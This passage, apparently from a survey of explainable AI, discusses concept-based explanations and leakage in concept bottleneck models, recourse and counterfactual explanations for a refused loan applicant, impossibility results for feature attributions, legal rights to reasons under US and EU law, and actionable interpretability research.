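Dictionary features have a similar problem, because researchers label each feature after looking at texts in which it is active. Suppose a feature labelled "French" is active in 100 passages of a sample, 80 of which are in French, and the sample contains 400 French passages. The label is wrong for a fifth of the passages where the feature is active, and the feature misses four fifths of the French passages. A researcher who reads only the passages with the strongest activity may see nothing but French and notice neither error. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reported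 that some features do hide several meanings. The missed passages matter most to someone who uses the feature to detect French, because a text can contain French even when the feature is inactive.

### Whether the listed concepts are enough

The simplest check is to compare a model's accuracy given only the concepts with its accuracy given the whole input. For the knee x-rays, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* also measured how well the true values of the ten concepts predict the grade. The error was 0.16, against 0.42 to 0.44 for models that had to predict the concepts from the x-ray. The ten concepts therefore nearly determine the grade, and most of the error comes from predicting them from the x-ray.

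For networks that nobody trained on concepts, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define a completeness score:

η = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

Each concept is a direction in one layer of the network. For every part of the input, the method measures how strongly the layer's activity points in each direction and sets weak values to zero. A small additional network rebuilds the layer's activity from these numbers, and the model's remaining layers use the result to make a prediction. The score is 1 if these predictions are as accurate as the original model's, and 0 if they are no better than guessing.

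In one experiment, a model classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90 per cent accuracy, and four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Since guessing would be right half the time, predictions from the four concepts must have been about 89 per cent accurate.

Yeh and colleagues also show why a list of important concepts can be inadequate. Suppose a model answers yes if an odd number of three concepts are present, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. The three together have a completeness of 1, but any two have a completeness of 0 because the missing one can always reverse the answer. An explanation that gives only two of the three true reasons would therefore not help predict the model's output.

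The score compares two accuracies, so it can hide disagreements. If the model is right about 90 of 100 reviews and the concept version is also right about 90, completeness is 1, but the two may disagree on as many as 20 reviews. It would be better to measure how often the concepts lead to the model's own answer. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula for this in the case of one yes-or-no concept c and a yes-or-no model h, with +1 for yes and −1 for no:

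½ + ½ × Σ |average of h when c = ℓ| × Pr(c = ℓ)

where the sum covers ℓ = +1 and ℓ = −1. Suppose half the pictures contain stripes, and the model says "zebra" for 90 per cent of those and for 20 per cent of the rest. The averages are 0.8 and −0.6, so the formula gives ½ + ½ × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.85. Someone who knows only whether a picture contains stripes can guess the model's answer 85 per cent of the time.

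A complete set of concepts may still be unreadable. Yeh and colleagues note that if a highly complete set of concepts makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on something hard to explain. Their method therefore also rewards concepts whose closest examples resemble each other. They compared it with ACE on artificial pictures containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. Twenty people looked at examples of the concepts each method found and named the shape the examples had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes from this method's examples and an average of three from ACE's. Shapes such as crosses are easy to name, though, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

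### Values that carry more than their names

High accuracy from concepts can also be misleading because of leakage, in which a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes. Most bottleneck models represent each concept by a probability, which can carry much more information than a yes or a no.

Suppose a model has to tell herons from swans, and its only concept is "large bird", which is true of both. The concept should be useless for this task, but the model can learn to output 0.90 for herons and 0.99 for swans, and to classify anything above 0.95 as a swan. Every prediction is then right, and both values round to 1, the correct answer for "large bird". The model's explanation for a swan is "swan, because it is a large bird". If a user confirms that a heron is large by changing its 0.90 to 1, the prediction changes to "swan".

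*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, ĉ the probabilities, c the yes-or-no concepts and H the remaining uncertainty about y. If herons and swans are equally common, knowing that a bird is large leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the probability as well leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit.

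The knee x-rays provided early evidence of this. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues reduced the list of ten concepts to one, trying each in turn. The table shows the errors in predicting the grade.

| How the model gets its concepts | One concept | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, with both halves of the model trained jointly | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
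| Predicted, with the second half trained on the first half's outputs | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Predicted, with the halves trained independently | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, removing nine of the ten concepts hardly affected the predicted grade. The remaining unit predicted the grade far better than the true value of its concept could have, so it must have carried other information about the knee. Joint training encourages this because it optimizes the concept units both to help predict the grade and to match their labels.

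*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that concept probabilities can leak information even under independent training, where the concept units are never trained on the final task. Margeloiu and colleagues thought such training might solve the problem. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to predict the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were both false for every remaining picture. A second network then used the two probabilities to decide whether each digit was odd or even. It was right 69 per cent of the time, rather than the 50 per cent expected without leakage. The probabilities reflected how much each digit looked like a 4 or a 5, which gave the second network information about which digit it was.

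They then replaced the named concepts with meaningless ones, each a random dividing line through the space of possible pictures. The task was again to tell odd digits from even.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network given all the pixels reached 99 per cent accuracy. A bottleneck model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its concepts are the right ones, especially if it has many.

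Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. Half the time these two have the same sign, which determines the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the missing number, so a model given only the true values of the two concepts can reach 75 per cent accuracy at best. Mahinpei and colleagues put the limit at about 83 per cent, but their own network reached 75 per cent with the true values. The jointly trained bottleneck model exceeded 90 per cent, and both of its units carried information about the missing number. The model also overstated the importance of one of its concepts.

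### How far the remedies work

Rounding every concept to yes or no is a partial remedy. It would reduce the heron-and-swan model to guessing. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with probabilities but fell to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, with rounded values. In the experiment with random concepts, however, 100 meaningless yes-or-no values still gave 78 per cent accuracy.

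Rounding also reduces accuracy if the list omits something important. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), treats an insufficient set of concepts as one cause of leakage. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), they kept the rounded concepts and added a side channel, a separate route for information the list leaves out. A side channel could distinguish swans from herons while "large bird" stayed at 1 for both. They also predicted the concepts one after another, so that the model could account for how they relate to each other.

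The side channel leaves the information that decides between heron and swan without a name. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) objects that this sacrifices both readability and the user's ability to correct the model.

According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage arises when the concepts don't fully determine the answer, which is usual in real problems. The rest of the input then contains useful information. A developer can discard it and accept more mistakes, let it through an unnamed channel, or find the missing concepts and add them to the list. Probably no training method can avoid this choice. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage as a guide. If concept probabilities predict the answer much better than their rounded values do, experts should look for concepts to add or refine.

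Leakage is also hard to notice because it doesn't make a model less accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that even accurate concepts can leak. In its example, a model identified men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The paper proposes measuring how much better the learned concepts predict the answer than the true ones do.

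A low leakage score doesn't always mean that a model's concepts explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of bottleneck model by how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than its true value does. The ordinary design scored 0.052, and two later designs leaked more, at 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. There is therefore little reason for its concepts to leak, but they also don't show what the prediction is based on. The comparison used only one training run of each design, so the small differences may not be reliable.

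### What people can do with a list of concepts

An accurate and complete list of concepts can still be too long. The bird models use 112 concepts, and some methods for explaining scenes draw on more than a thousand. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 online workers to find out how many concepts people can handle. Each participant saw ten pictures. One group received concept explanations and marked which concepts were present in each picture. The computer used their answers to calculate a score for each of four possible classes, and they then had to say which class the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

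| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. The experimenters used only pictures for which the correct concepts led to the model's prediction, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100 per cent. Participants scored more than a third below that because they misjudged what was in the pictures. They did only about four points better with concepts than with examples, which took less time, and results varied so much between participants that this gap may be due to chance.

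The workers also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after seeing how many predictions each length accounted for. Eighty-two per cent preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should contain no more than 32 concepts. This limit comes from the workers' stated preferences, because the recognition test stopped at 32. Recognition fell by 11 points between 8 and 16 concepts, so a shorter list would be safer for anyone who has to check the concepts. The workers had little experience of machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

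Ramaswamy and colleagues cite interviews with users of a bird-identification app, who found that explanations based on concepts or parts resembled the way people reason and so preferred them to heatmaps and examples. That resemblance makes an explanation plausible, but not necessarily faithful.

### Concepts without names

All these methods describe what a network has learnt in existing words. In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (who had led the work on TCAV) argued that we may lack words for what models represent, and that we should coin new ones. If a network groups things in a way that no human language does, even the closest existing word will be misleading.

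Bhusal and colleagues call it "fundamentally flawed" to assume that a network relies on the same features as people. For one network that recognises rabbits, an earlier method gave the head as the most important concept, while theirs gave the fur. They concede that the head may seem more natural to people, but their concepts preserved the network's predictions better. This example supports the claim that networks differ from people more than the claim that people lack words for the features networks use, since "fur" is an ordinary word.

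One reply is that a phrase can describe a concept for which English has no noun, such as "fur on the side of the body, seen close up". Another is that people can understand a concept without having a name for it. In the tests by Ghorbani and colleagues, people could nearly always tell which image pieces belonged together, even though they often disagreed about what to call them. For one group of pieces, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

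Another, more ordinary reason for failing to find a name is that the method has extracted a mixture of several things. Coining a word for such a mixture would make it look like a real concept. To tell a mixture from a real concept that has no name yet, researchers could teach people the new word with one set of examples, then ask them to predict when the concept will be active in pictures or texts they haven't seen. If people can do this, the word has a usable meaning, and researchers can test whether changing the concept inside the network has the effect people expect.

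## Whether a person can act on the scores behind a decision

The refused applicant has four exact scores for four facts with ordinary names, but she still has to work out how to get the loan. Any one of four changes would be enough with the other three facts unchanged, but they ask very different things of her:

| Input feature | Feature score | Change that brings approval | What she can do |
|---|---|---|---|
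| Income | −0.5 | 10 thousand more | Look for better-paid work |
| Missed payments | −0.4 | none on record | Correct the record if it is wrong, or wait for the entry to expire |
| Age | −0.4 | 25 years older | Nothing but wait |
| Years in job | −0.3 | five more years | Stay where she is |

Income has the largest negative score, but to fix it the applicant would have to earn a quarter more than she does now. Her missed payment and her age both score −0.4. She can't change her age, but clearing the missed payment from her record would raise s by 0.8, from −0.5 to 0.3. The gain is twice the size of the score because the score is measured against the average applicant, who has half a missed payment on record, while clearing her record removes a whole one.

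Staying in the job has the smallest score and may be the easiest option. It takes about 4.2 years instead of the five the table suggests, because she also gets older as she waits. Each year adds 0.1 for the job and 0.02 for age, so she gains the 0.5 she needs to reach the threshold in 0.5/0.12 years.

The scores don't even show whether she should raise or lower a feature. Income and missed payments both have negative scores, but she needs a higher income and fewer missed payments. A contribution measured against a baseline doesn't show what a person can change, how hard the change would be or what side effects it would have. Leake's point that an explanation's value depends on the goal applies here, because the scores explain a past decision and she wants to know how to get a different one in the future.

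### Counterfactual explanations

Instead of giving scores, an explanation can describe a change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. Such a statement is true of the model but doesn't describe how the model works. They propose using these statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time.

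To find a counterfactual, a program looks for an input x′ that is close to the original input x and produces the desired output y′:

min over x′, max over λ, of [ λ × ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′) ]

The first term penalises outputs that differ from y′, and d measures the distance between x and x′. In practice, the program keeps increasing λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest the distance

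d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median gap between people's values for feature k and the median value. Dividing by it puts income and years on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

The scale affects the advice. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 10 thousand for income and four years for time in the job. Earning 10 thousand more is then a distance of 1 and staying five more years is 1.25, so the change in income is closer. At a bank whose customers earn similar salaries, the deviation for income might be only 5 thousand. The same raise is then a distance of 2, so staying in the job is closer, although the applicant and the model are the same. If more than half of the customers have no missed payments, the deviation for that feature is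 zero. The formula then divides by zero, and the bank has to pick another scale.

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With a plain squared distance, it proposed impossible earlier grades such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the scaled distance, it left the earlier grades alone and changed the exam scores. But one black student would have received an average prediction only if the exam score had been 33.5 and the student had been white. Nobody can act on that advice, but it is still valuable to someone who wants to contest the prediction, because it shows that the network's output depends on race.

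Most research on counterfactuals has concentrated on one kind, the closest input with a different outcome. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several others, some of which explain the whole model instead of a single decision. It finds that nearly all existing methods for explaining single decisions belong to one family.

### Recourse within limits

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. They look for the cheapest action a that solves

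min cost(a; x) such that f(x + a) = approval and a is in A(x)

Here A(x) is the set of actions feasible for a person with features x. It can exclude changes to age, allow someone to gain a doctorate but not lose one, and rule out a fractional number of credit cards. For linear models, a standard solver found the easiest action, or proved that there was none, in less than a tenth of a second.

The proof matters because an ordinary search for counterfactuals can fail even when a workable action exists. Suppose our applicant needs the loan within a year, can't clear the missed payment, and can raise her income by at most 5 thousand by then. She can add at most 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.37 to s, but she needs 0.5. Nothing she can do this year will get her the loan, and she is better off knowing that than spending the year trying.

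A person may have no recourse even when anyone can read the model. Ustun and colleagues show that everyone has recourse under a linear model if it uses only features that people can change and doesn't give everybody the same answer. If the model also includes a feature that nobody can change, and the other features have limits, some people may have no recourse. Removing the limits gives everyone recourse in theory, but approval could then require someone to raise their income from 50,000 dollars to a million. An audit therefore has to measure how difficult the required changes are, as well as whether recourse exists.

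Their program can also list several actions, each enough by itself to change the decision. In a made-up example, an applicant could cut the number of credit cards from five to three, reduce a debt from 3,250 to 1,000 dollars, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. Applicants can then judge for themselves which action is easiest.

### Actions with side effects

The sum x + a assumes that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. The 4.2 years show that this can be wrong even for the simplest model. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives an example where the difference is larger. Someone earns 75,000 dollars and has savings of 25,000, so salary + 5 × savings is 200,000. To get a loan, they need that total to reach 225,000. Counterfactual explanations would suggest raising their salary to 100,000 or their savings to 30,000.

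But suppose that people save 30 per cent of their salary, so that

savings = 0.3 × salary + U

where U stands for everything else that affects a person's savings. Karimi and colleagues calculate the effect of a raise in three steps:

1. Work out U from the person's present situation: 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, 85,000.
3. Recalculate the savings: 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000.

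The total is now 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000, so a raise of 10,000 is enough. The nearest counterfactual demanded 25,000 if the person changed only the salary. In general, their method solves

min cost(A; x) such that h(x_A) = approval and A is feasible

where h is the model, A is an action and x_A is the person's whole set of features after the action and its consequences.

An action can also fail because of its side effects. In another example from Karimi and colleagues, a farming team moves a rice field uphill because a counterfactual explanation recommends a higher altitude. Every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the predicted harvest may not improve. They prove that acting on a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce the intended input only if the changed features don't affect other features.

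This approach also separates features that people can change directly from those that change in other ways. An applicant can't set her credit score directly, but it may rise when her savings do. Her age will also rise while she does something else, though she can't raise it at will.

On German credit data, the method's recommendation for a 32-year-old man was to wait a year and ask for 800 dollars less. Following the nearest counterfactual would have meant waiting six years. For 50 refused people, actions taken from counterfactuals required on average 39 per cent more total change than the method's with one type of model and 65 per cent more with another, with each feature's change divided by its range. Total change is a reasonable stand-in for effort, but nobody asked the applicants whether they would rather wait or borrow less.

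A bigger difficulty is that the method needs the correct causal equations. People with higher salaries may save more because they are generally careful, in which case a raise wouldn't increase their savings. The person who followed the advice would then have 85,000 + 125,000 = 210,000 and be refused again. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that developers may learn the equations from data by assuming that no such hidden factor exists, which can be unrealistic.

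Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also note that treating features as independent makes sense when people use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data. For example, if the bank recorded the missed payment in error, correcting it changes nothing else about the applicant. The assumption is not justified when the advice is to find a new job, because that can change other features too.

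### What the advice takes for granted

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object to any explanation that highlights a few features for the person. They identify four assumptions behind such explanations.

Most importantly, a change in a feature must correspond to something a person can do. "Increase your income to 50 thousand" could mean changing jobs, which would reset our applicant's years in the job to zero. With a new salary of 52 thousand she would have s = −0.1, and the bank would refuse her again even though she had done more than it asked. She would need 54 thousand to pass. If she instead stayed for two years and her pay rose by 6 thousand, she would pass with 46 thousand. Causal recourse can handle this if the bank describes the action as "change jobs" and works out its effect on both income and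 years in the job.

Another assumption is that the spread of values in the data can put features on a common scale. The example of the two banks shows how arbitrary the result can be. Ustun and colleagues let users supply their own cost function, which is better, but the bank still has to learn what each applicant finds hard. Barocas and colleagues see a dilemma, because the bank is being paternalistic if it guesses and has to pry into people's lives if it asks.

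Explanations also tend to ignore the rest of a person's life. Working extra shifts might satisfy the bank but leave the applicant unable to care for a parent. Listing several options helps somewhat, because she can reject the ones that don't suit her without telling the bank why.

Finally, the advice assumes that the model is stable and monotonic and has only two outcomes. If the bank raised its threshold from 0 to 0.2 while she waited, she would need 5.8 years in total, not 4.2. The bank could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would then bear the risk that circumstances change. A model is monotonic if improving an input, such as raising income, never lowers the score. If the model isn't monotonic, she might be approved with an income of 50 thousand but refused with 60 thousand. And if the bank offers loans at different interest rates, approval alone may not be the outcome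 she wants.

Choosing which features to mention also gives the bank power over the applicant, which it may use in its own interest, for instance by recommending the change that earns it the most in fees. Giving people more options reduces this power but reveals more of the model, which companies want to keep secret. These problems are reasons to state advice as an action with a time limit and to tell the applicant what the advice assumes about everything else, not to withhold it.

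### Advice that has to jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that giving people recourse can conflict with giving nearly identical applicants nearly identical explanations, even though such consistency seems fair.

They treat a list of scores φ(x) as a direction in which to move. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some change within reach would work, the scores point towards one:

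φ(x) = α × (y − x)

Here y is an input within distance δ of x that gives the person the desired result, and α is any positive number. The definition is lenient because the scores can be of any size and can point to any change that works. The other requirement is continuity, which means a tiny change in x never makes the scores jump.

Suppose a model accepts people when their only feature, x, is at most −1 or at least 1, and people can change x by up to 1.5. The sign of the score should tell them which way to change it. Someone at −0.6 can reach −1 but not 1, so the score has to be negative. Someone at 0.6 can reach only 1, so the score has to be positive. If the score varies continuously with x, it must be zero somewhere in between. Everyone in that range can reach at least one of the thresholds, but a score of zero doesn't point to either. For this model, therefore, no method can give scores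 that vary continuously and also point everyone who can be accepted in a direction that works.

The conflict depends on how much people can change x. If they could change it by at most 0.5, nobody whose x is strictly between −0.5 and 0.5 could reach either end. A score of zero would do them no harm, so the conflict would disappear.

The theorem is that for any δ there is a continuous model with this problem. It assumes that what people want depends only on the model's output before and after the change, and that some change of output would satisfy a person who isn't satisfied now. The possible inputs must also include a straight line longer than δ along which people can move. These assumptions are weak, but they guarantee only that some models have the problem, not that all do. Even a simple quadratic function can produce the conflict.

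Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a website that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The example came from Van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. If the person and the background are almost equally bright, making the background either darker or lighter would help. For one such picture, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and two other gradient methods all produced flat heatmaps, which give every pixel the same score. A user who followed any of them would change every pixel by the same amount, which leaves the contrast unchanged, so the website would still reject the picture.

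One of several ways around the problem is to give the nearest counterfactual, which always provides recourse if any is within reach. The advice changes abruptly only where two accepted inputs are equally close. In the example, someone at −0.01 should go down by 0.99 and someone at 0.01 should go up by 0.99, and both changes work. The abrupt change becomes a nuisance if a person's value drifts slightly while she is following the advice and the next letter reverses it. Showing both options would avoid this.

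There is no jump if the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs contains only accepted inputs. Each refused person then has a single nearest accepted point, which moves smoothly as the person's features change. The loan model meets this condition, as does every linear model with two outcomes, but Fokkema and colleagues consider it too restrictive for most real models. When continuity and recourse conflict, they would give up continuity first, because the purpose of the explanation is to provide recourse.

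### When scores do no better than guessing

Before acting on a score, people need to know whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that people can't reliably learn this from some of the most popular scores. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the output and the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score is the score it would get from its own function alone.

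To see the problem, take a model with one feature, an input of 2 and a baseline of 0. Completeness then forces the score to be f(2) − f(0). Compare these two models:

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | f(3) | Score at 2 | Effect of a small increase at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | output rises |
| Rises to 2, then falls | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | output falls |

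Both models give the feature a score of 1, but the person at 2 should raise the feature under one model and lower it under the other. The score depends on how the model's output changes all the way from the baseline to 2, while the person only wants to know how it changes near 2.

The theorem extends this to any number of features and any rule for reading the scores. Suppose a reader uses the scores to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near x, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the rule's worst success rate among models that fit the first description, and sensitivity is its worst success rate among those that fit the second. Then

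specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the scores can do better.

The result depends on two assumptions. The baseline must include some values outside the range of changes the person is considering. The set of possible models must also include ones that combine the behaviour in question near x with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of a reasonable size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models don't.

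Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond the worst-case models in the proof. For the simple family of functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve, they prove that under a suitable baseline the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then varied single features by up to a tenth of their range to find out which direction raised the output. Shapley values and integrated gradients predicted this direction with close to chance accuracy in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than chance on the images.

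The experiments are less conclusive than the theorem because they used a simple rule that took a high score to mean "increase this feature". That rule would fail on the loan even though the model is linear, because an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score for it but should still raise it. Dividing each score by the feature's distance from the baseline would recover the loan model's weights exactly. Integrated gradients also generally did better when the baseline was the lowest values, which no feature can be below. So part of the failure may come from how the experimenters read the scores. But people do read scores this way, and the theorem shows that for networks no reading works in every case.

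Bilodeau and colleagues do not rule out other methods. Gradients give the correct answer for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, we can run the model on the changed inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and we want to know whether a change of up to 5 per cent in one feature could move the output by more than 1 per cent. Their formula gives a 92 per cent chance of detecting this with five random trials, and no false alarms. With ten features at once, it takes roughly 20,000 trials to exceed 90 per cent, because the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features. To answer the applicant's question about income, a bank clerk could enter incomes of 45, 50 and 55 thousand and read the results.

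### From preferences to choices

These experiments used datasets and fixed rules instead of people deciding what to do. People's stated preferences are a separate question. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* cites Ruth Byrne's argument that people affected by a decision often prefer explanations that show how to get a better outcome. Sokol and Flach also report that people prefer explanations they can use as guidelines, such as one about how many loans they have rather than their age.

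People's preference for a kind of advice isn't evidence that it works. A direct test would give some people feature scores and others counterfactuals, ask everyone to choose a change they could realistically make, and run the model on the changed applications. It would also have to record how hard each change would be to make, since almost any application would pass with a high enough income.

Sokol and Flach also warn that an action can change the model's decision without changing the outcome the model is meant to predict. Borrowing from relatives on the day of the application might raise a bank balance enough for approval, but it wouldn't make the applicant more likely to repay.

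### Legal duties to give reasons

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders that refuse credit to send the applicant a notice with the specific reasons. As Barocas and colleagues describe, the lender must disclose the actual reasons and include every principal one, and in practice it lists at most four. But the notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

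The official commentary on Regulation B suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For our loan, these gaps are the feature scores with the average applicant as baseline, so income comes first. The lender can instead measure the gaps from the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose they average an income of 45 thousand, four years in the job, an age of 35 and one missed payment, which gives s = 0.15. The gaps are then −0.25 for income, −0.2 for years in the job, −0.2 for age and 0 for missed payments. This method doesn't count the missed payment as a reason, although clearing it would bring approval.

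Neither method uses the approval threshold as its point of comparison, so neither is designed to find recourse. According to Barocas and colleagues, principal reasons justify a decision by disclosing what counted most against a person, while counterfactuals guide her next attempt. An applicant could reasonably want both, and Ustun and colleagues propose that the notice also list changes that would be sufficient for approval.

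The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that this wasn't a binding right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice took a different view in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

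Under the judgment, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is also not a sufficient explanation, because the person couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court didn't make it compulsory or require that the change be one she could make. If a company claims that an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

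Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person demand an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about her, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The article doesn't mention recourse, so a bank might comply without telling the applicant what to change. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, so it is uncertain how much a refused applicant can rely on the article before then.

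## Whether developers and expert users can act on an explanation

A developer can retrain or edit a model, and an expert user such as a doctor can overrule its advice, whereas a refused applicant can change only her own circumstances. An explanation helps developers and expert users if it leads to a better model or a better decision, and some researchers now want to judge explanations mainly by whether they do.

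### A definition of actionable work

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call work on explaining models actionable if its findings guide actions with a purpose outside that field, such as making a model safer or more accurate. By an action they mean a decision that people make because of the finding and would not have made otherwise. They describe such work on two scales:

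- Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action. A remark that the findings "could inform safety research" is at the low end, and instructions that a developer could follow line by line are at the high end.
- Validation is how strong the evidence is that the action works, from an untested suggestion to a systematic evaluation.

Suppose an auditor finds that the bank's model relies heavily on age. Advice to remove age and refit the other weights is concrete, unlike advice to think about fairness. But the change isn't validated until someone checks how well the new model predicts repayment and how it treats young applicants.

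In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory, in which patterns in the text act as keys to stored information. They recommended no specific action, so Orgad and colleagues place this work at the low end of both scales. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used the same idea to edit a model's weights, which lets a developer change a stored fact without retraining the whole model. That method is at the high end of both scales because it is precise and Meng and colleagues tested it.

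Orgad and colleagues give researchers a checklist:

1. Define the problem that the work should eventually solve.
2. Identify the audience, such as developers, doctors or policymakers.
3. State which decisions or changes the findings make possible.
4. Carry out the proposed action and measure its effects.
5. Test it on large models and real data.
6. Check that it beats standard alternatives such as prompting, works in other settings, leaves the model's other abilities intact and gives explanations that the audience can use.

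Orgad and colleagues argue that much current interpretability work is not actionable enough. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. That figure may overstate the problem, because one reviewer's opinion was enough for a paper to count, or understate it, because people who submit to such a workshop have presumably tried harder than most to be useful. Orgad and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Marius Mosbach and colleagues, which found that when researchers cited interpretability papers, they usually did not credit those papers with changing how people train, design or evaluate models.

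Part of the reason is that conferences accept papers just for presenting a new method. Many experiments also use simplified tasks, such as predicting a single next word, and researchers often compare their methods only with each other's. Outsiders may lack the expertise to apply the methods. Most methods also need access to a model's internal numbers, which companies often keep private for the most powerful models.

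David Bau defends research driven by curiosity, arguing that nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work has value and ask only that the field track what its findings make possible. Their own example supports Bau, because a reviewer who applied the checklist in 2021 would have rated Geva's work low a year before it led to a practical method. The checklist therefore seems better for judging a line of research over several years than a single paper.

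Another objection is that safety should be the only goal, since insights that improve a model's performance may also make it more dangerous. Orgad and colleagues want to count benefits to both safety and performance. They concede more to people who doubt that explanations help anyone build better models at all. These doubters need decisive evidence that explanations beat the alternatives with little extra effort, and many lines of research have no such evidence.

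### Smiles, glasses and a copyright tag

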